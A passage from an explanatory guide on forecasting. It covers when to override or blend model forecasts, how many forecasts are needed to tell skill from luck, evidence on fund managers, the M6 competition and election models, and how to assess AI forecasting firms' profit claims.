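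In general, let *b* be the share of her changes that the outcomes bear out, here 800/2,000, or 0.4. The reduction in average squared error is

full override: (2*b* − 1) × average squared change

half override: (*b* − 0.25) × average squared change.

A full override therefore helps only if *b* is above 0.5, while a half override helps whenever *b* is above 0.25. The half override also beats the full one unless *b* is above 0.75. If a forecaster does not know how good her overrides are, halving them is the better choice over a wide range of *b*, from 0.25 to 0.75.

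A fixed, equal mix of the two forecasts limits the damage from both kinds of mistake. It halves the harm the shopkeeper does if the model is exactly right and her change is a whim, and it still moves the forecast halfway towards the truth if she is right and the model has missed something. But it also gives only half the weight to a decisive fact such as a broken leg. Averaging 90% with 0% would give the professor an absurd 45% chance of going to the cinema, so a sensible mixing rule needs an exception for such facts.

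*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives the broadest evidence on leaving the decision to a person. The meta-analysis covers 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

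The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better, the combination was worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may be better at telling when the AI has made a mistake. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, which are the tasks most like forecasting. Tasks that involved creating something showed gains, but they made up only about a tenth of the comparisons.

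This does not contradict Blattberg and Hoch. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, so the experiments mostly tested overriding rather than fixed mixing. They also set a demanding standard, because in practice nobody may know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better. Where the record shows that the model is clearly better, as with hurricane tracks, each override needs a stronger reason, and a fixed mix should give the model more than half the weight.

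### Keeping a record of overrides

A forecaster can find out whether her own overrides help by keeping a log:

1. Save the model's forecast before changing it.
2. Write down the new forecast and the fact behind it, in words that a colleague could check, and say why the model does not already reflect that fact. If there is no such fact, leave the forecast alone.
3. Skip changes that are small compared with the model's typical error.
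4. Make the full change only for reasons on a short list agreed beforehand, such as a closed street or a cancelled order. Halve all other changes.
5. Log the changes considered and rejected as well, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecaster is too cautious.
6. Once the outcome is known, work out the error of the model alone, of the full override and of the half override.
7. Every few months, compare the three separately for upward and downward changes and for each kind of reason. Stop making the kinds that do worse than the model. If one reason keeps coming up and the changes work, add it to the model as a predictor.

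The shopkeeper's log might begin like this:

| Reason | Her change | Sales minus model's forecast | Error of the model | Error with full change | Error with half change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bus stop | +£2,000 | +£500 | £500 | £1,500 | £500 |
| Roadworks | −£3,000 | −£2,400 | £2,400 | £600 | £900 |
| A good feeling about summer | +£1,000 | −£300 | £300 | £1,300 | £800 |
| Average | | | £1,067 | £1,133 | £733 |

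Her full changes made the average error slightly worse, and halving them would have cut it by almost a third. To estimate *b*, she multiplies each change by the figure in the next column, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared changes. The estimate is 0.56 for all three changes together, but 0.8 for the roadworks and only 0.14 for the two upward changes. Three cases are far too few to judge her by. If the pattern held over many more cases, she should keep making the full change for roadworks and leave the model's forecast unchanged when she merely feels hopeful.

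## Telling skill from luck

The smaller the shopkeeper's advantage, the more overrides she must log to show that they help. Even the best forecaster has only a small advantage when chance largely decides the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster answers yes-or-no questions about the 60/40 events described earlier. She always gives 60% to the answer she favours and is right 60% of the time, which is the best anyone could do on such events. Over 20 questions, someone flipping a coin would still get more right than she does about one time in five.

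### How many questions it takes

By convention, researchers plan a test to have 5% significance and 80% power. Here this means that a coin-flipper would land significantly above or below 50% only 5% of the time, while a forecaster this skilled would pass 80% of the time. To show that she is right more than half the time, she needs

[(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 190 questions.

The 0.1 is her advantage over 50%. The 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single answer (counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong) for the coin-flipper and for her. The 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the chosen significance level and power.

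To show that her Brier score beats that of someone who always says 50%, she needs about four times as many questions. She scores 0.16 when she is right and 0.36 when she is wrong, compared with 0.25 for saying 50%. She therefore gains 0.09 on each right answer and loses 0.11 on each wrong one. Her average gain is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.098, so she needs

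[(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.098 ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 750 questions.

The two numbers differ because a wrong answer worsens her Brier score more than a right one improves it. To do as well as she would by always saying 50%, she has to be right 55% of the time, because the break-even point is always halfway between 50% and the stated probability. Her 60% is ten points above 50% but only five above break-even, and halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed to tell her skill from luck. Someone who says 60% and is right 55% of the time does know something, but her overconfidence cancels the benefit.

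| Probability she states, and share she gets right | Questions to show she is right more than half the time | Questions to show a better Brier score than always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 3,100 |
| 60% | 190 | 750 |
| 70% | 47 | 165 |
| 80% | 19 | 56 |

### The best of many

These numbers apply to a forecaster chosen before her results were known. If 1,024 people each answer ten questions by flipping a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. There is a 63% chance that at least one person does.

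Asking more questions does not remove the problem. Over 190 questions, the best of 1,024 coin-flippers will typically be right about 62% of the time, more than the skilled forecaster can expect.

Suppose that ten of the 1,024 people are skilled and right 60% of the time. Each of the ten has a 0.6% chance of getting ten out of ten, so on average they produce 0.06 perfect records, while the coin-flippers produce 0.99. Somebody with a perfect record therefore has about a 6% chance of being skilled. Her results on the next ten questions are a fairer test, because nobody used them to pick her.

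### Why competition makes prices hard to predict

In financial markets, advantages are small and the number of competitors is huge. Suppose traders learn something that makes a £100 share worth £110. They will keep buying until the price is close to £110, after which the news no longer helps anyone predict the price. The next price change depends on information that traders don't have yet. A company's share price can therefore be hard to forecast even when its profits are easy to forecast.

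The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices reflect all available information, so nobody can consistently beat the market. It would help explain why so many published predictors of share returns failed on later data. The hypothesis can't be exactly true, because somebody has to earn enough from research to make it worth doing.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *The M6 forecasting competition*, suggest that competition eroded Warren Buffett's advantage over the market. From 1965 to 2002 his company, Berkshire Hathaway, easily beat the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. From 2003 to 2022 there was no significant difference. They think imitators are a major reason, although Berkshire had also grown much larger. A comparison that starts in 1965 still shows Berkshire ahead by about ten percentage points a year, but nearly all of that lead comes from the years before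 2003.

### Skill and luck among fund managers

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, start from an accounting argument. Passive investors hold a slice of the whole market and earn its return before costs. Active investors own the rest of the same market, so before costs they must also earn its return on average. Some of them can beat the market only if others trail it, and after fees the group as a whole trails it.

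Fama and French examined 3,156 US share funds from 1984 to 2006. Together, the funds roughly matched comparable passive portfolios before fees and trailed them by 0.8% to 1% a year after fees. But the results of skilled and unskilled managers might have cancelled out, so they simulated a world without differences in skill. They subtracted each fund's average advantage or disadvantage from its monthly returns. Then, 10,000 times, they drew 273 months at random, using the same months for every fund, and measured each fund's performance again.

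The table compares t-statistics, which divide a fund's estimated advantage by its standard error.

| Position among the funds | Luck alone | Real funds before fees | Real funds after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.19 | −2.84 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.62 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 2.04 | 1.54 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 3.03 | 2.47 |

Before fees, the best funds did better than luck would explain and the worst did worse, so some managers probably have skill. The evidence is not overwhelming, because about 8% of the simulations produced a higher 95th percentile than the real funds did. After fees, even the top funds' results look like luck plus just enough skill to cover costs.

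Fama and French estimate that funds' true advantages before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. If luck typically moves a fund five points away from its benchmark in a year, detecting a 1.25% advantage with the usual significance and power would take about 125 years of returns. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that Fama and French's method can miss real skill even when some funds have large advantages, while a rival method finds skill where there is none. More managers may therefore be skilled than the table suggests, but investors would still struggle to identify them.

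#### Recent figures

*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. The share trailing their index was 74% for funds investing in mid-sized US companies and 38% for emerging-market funds. Fees don't fully explain this underperformance, since 67% of large-company accounts managed for institutions trailed the index in 2025 even before fees (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*).

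A single year's figures are weak evidence of skill, because managers often make the same bets. If most of them give the largest companies less weight than the index does, most will trail the index whenever those companies outperform the rest of the market.

Whether funds stay ahead is a better test of skill. ETF Trends reports that of the US share funds in the top quarter of their category in 2021, 0.46% stayed there every year through 2025. Chance alone would give 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. Among funds that invest in mid-sized companies, none stayed in the top quarter. That is unremarkable, because if a hundred such funds had started there, chance alone would leave an average of only 0.39. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026), which reports this result, calls it even more pronounced.

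This test is also weak. If skill varied as much as Fama and French estimate, and luck varied by five points a year, only about 0.9% of the top funds would have stayed at the top. Among a few hundred funds, the difference between 0.4% and 0.9% is only one or two funds. The figures rule out a large group of managers who win year after year, but they don't rule out modest skill.

Records that cover only surviving funds make active funds look more successful than they were, because they leave out the funds that closed. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* reports that 66% of the active funds that invested in large, fast-growing US companies 20 years ago have since closed, and that fewer than 1% of the original group beat their passive benchmark.

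### A contest in forecasting and investing

The M6 competition tested forecasts and investments together, in real time. Every four weeks for about a year from March 2022, teams could submit new forecasts for 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each of these 100 assets, they gave the probability that its return would rank in the top fifth, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio. The benchmark forecast gave every asset a 20% chance for each fifth, and the benchmark portfolio invested equally in all 100. The organisers judged portfolios by return relative to risk.

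Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, 38 (23%) beat the benchmark forecast, 47 (29%) beat the benchmark portfolio and 11 (7%) beat both. If success at forecasting and investing were unrelated, about 11 teams would be expected to beat both (23% of 29% of 163). Makridakis and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two kinds of success (0.04). The 11 teams' forecasts were at most 2.2% more accurate than the benchmark.

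Three teams beat the benchmark forecast in all 12 periods. If each of the 163 teams had a 50% chance in each period, even one perfect run would have been unlikely, so these three probably had skill. They may have predicted how much prices would move rather than in which direction. A bond fund with a steady price, for example, seldom finishes in the top or bottom fifth.

The investment results look more like luck. The best team beat the benchmark portfolio in 11 of 12 periods. If 163 people each flipped a coin 12 times, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them got 11 or more heads.

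The low success rates partly reflect a lack of effort. Only 26 of the 163 teams updated their entries every time, and 39 never updated them. But even the 38 teams with the better forecasts were overconfident. When they gave a probability well above 30%, the outcome happened less often than they said.

### Elections every four years and questions every week

US presidential elections offer far fewer tests of skill than markets do. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long a forecaster would need to have a 95% chance of calling more winners than a pundit who guesses at random. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as the website FiveThirtyEight had been over four elections, would need 24 elections, or 96 years. One who is right 95% of the time would need 24 years, and one who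 is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

Ranking good models takes even longer. Suppose the favourite's true chance is 89% in every election. A forecaster who always says 89% needs 2,588 years for a 95% chance of a better Brier score than a rival who always says 85%.

Results from individual states might seem to solve the problem, since each election has about 50 of them. But when polls overstate a party's support in one state, they often do so in others. If a model's errors in any two states have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* states provide as much information about its accuracy as

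*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent ones. With 51 results and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating it as the truth, and compared its forecasts with four alternatives. Using state-level Brier scores, they needed 14 to 22 elections to show that the true model was better. Using the average error in the electoral vote, they needed at least 39, and more than 1,000 for one alternative.

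Models that take centuries to tell apart are often so similar that the choice between them hardly affects accuracy. Forecasting 85% when the true probability is 89% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0016. The results are a stronger argument against claims that one model has been shown to be better. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the vote share by 0.9 points on average, and forecasts based on the economy and similar factors missed by 1.0.

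Skill is much easier to identify where many questions close within months. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, each lasting six to eight months, to study what predicts a person's later accuracy. Psychological tests, especially of intelligence, were useful when few questions had closed. As more closed, past accuracy became the better predictor. This fits the finding that most superforecasters keep their status from one year to the next.

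Even with many questions, a plain average of past scores can misrepresent skill, because people choose which questions to answer and when, and questions become easier as the closing date approaches. Himmelstein and colleagues therefore accounted for the time left and for how well each question separated good forecasters from poor ones. Their approach measured skill better than simpler methods did.

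### AI systems that report large profits

In July 2026 Alexander described two claims that founders of the companies Preseen and FutureSearch had made to him. One said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The other said that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both, though he notes that the stock-market result could be luck.

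#### Preseen's $2 million

At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because otherwise the average bettor using it would make a profit. Luck is therefore a poor explanation if somebody picked the account in advance, but a better one if the account became known because it won. If a million accounts had tried, as many as 17 could be expected to succeed by luck, although few people would risk everything so many times in a row. Preseen's strong results in the Metaculus Cup also make skill more likely.

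But a program can make money by trading without being good at forecasting. It can react to news faster than other traders, or buy a contract on one market and sell it for more on another. The $2 million figure comes from the founder, and an outsider couldn't judge it without knowing whether the company added money later and whether it ran other accounts that lost money.

The winners are not typical. *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (The Motley Fool, 2026) reports that over 82% of accounts on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, lost money in 2025. This doesn't prove that most users lacked skill, since someone who buys a fairly priced 10-cent contract loses nine times out of ten. More traders are also entering these markets. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an investing app that now lets its customers' AI agents trade on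 them. More entrants will produce more big winners by luck alone, and if the agents are good, they will also make prices harder to beat.

#### FutureSearch's portfolio

On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500 and built a hypothetical portfolio with 51 bets on shares rising and 231 on shares falling. It reported that by May 2026 the portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return divided by volatility) of 3.1 and an alpha (return beyond what its exposure to the market would explain) of 21% a year.

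A later version of FutureSearch's public record gives the portfolio an alpha of 10.9% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.45, compared with 1.51 for the index. These figures imply yearly returns of about 21% for the portfolio and 20% for the index. The alpha is larger than that one-point gap because the portfolio was only about half as sensitive to market movements, so it would be expected to earn less than the index.

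The same figures imply that luck would typically move the alpha by about 13 points in a year. After roughly one year, 10.9% is less than one standard error from zero. If 10.9% were the true advantage, detecting it with the usual significance and power would take about 11 years. The portfolio's 282 bets all date from the same day, so they share much of their luck. The results also leave out trading commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them.

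The evidence that FutureSearch can forecast events is much stronger. Its results page lists 11 two-week contests that began between June and October 2026, with 111 to 407 entrants each. FutureSearch won three and finished in the top 6% in all 11, which luck cannot plausibly explain. But it was competing against other bots, so these results don't show that it can beat the market price, as a trader must.

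In February 2026 FutureSearch published 153 forecasts alongside Kalshi's prices. This is a good kind of test because it fixes the forecasts in advance, includes the failures and uses the market price as the baseline. However, the forecasts are not all independent. Of the 30 largest disagreements with the market, six concerned the US acquiring Greenland or other territory, and FutureSearch gave a lower probability than the market in all six. Betting only on the largest disagreements would also tend to select questions on which the AI had made a large mistake, so the profits would probably be smaller than the gaps between forecast and price suggest.

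Complete records from every account a company has run, including deposits, fees and losing trades, would show whether its past profits are real. To show that its profits come from forecasting, the company could publish its forecasts and a fixed betting rule before trading, and let someone else compare each forecast with the price at the time. At prices near 50 cents, it would take about 190 independent bets to confirm an advantage of ten percentage points, and about 780 to confirm an advantage of five.

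### Questions to ask of any record

1. How many independent forecasts does it contain? Count separate events, not contracts, trades or states. If one piece of news would decide several forecasts, count them as little more than one.
2. What is the baseline? In a market, use the price at the time of the forecast and subtract all costs. Elsewhere, use the base rate or the best simple rule.
3. When did somebody choose this forecaster, this starting date and this measure of success? If they chose after seeing the results, judge the forecaster on what happened afterwards.
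4. Out of how many entrants? Include closed funds and abandoned accounts. Multiply their number by the chance that one unskilled entrant would do this well. If the answer is close to 1 or higher, luck is enough to explain the record, and if it is below about 0.05, luck is an unlikely explanation.
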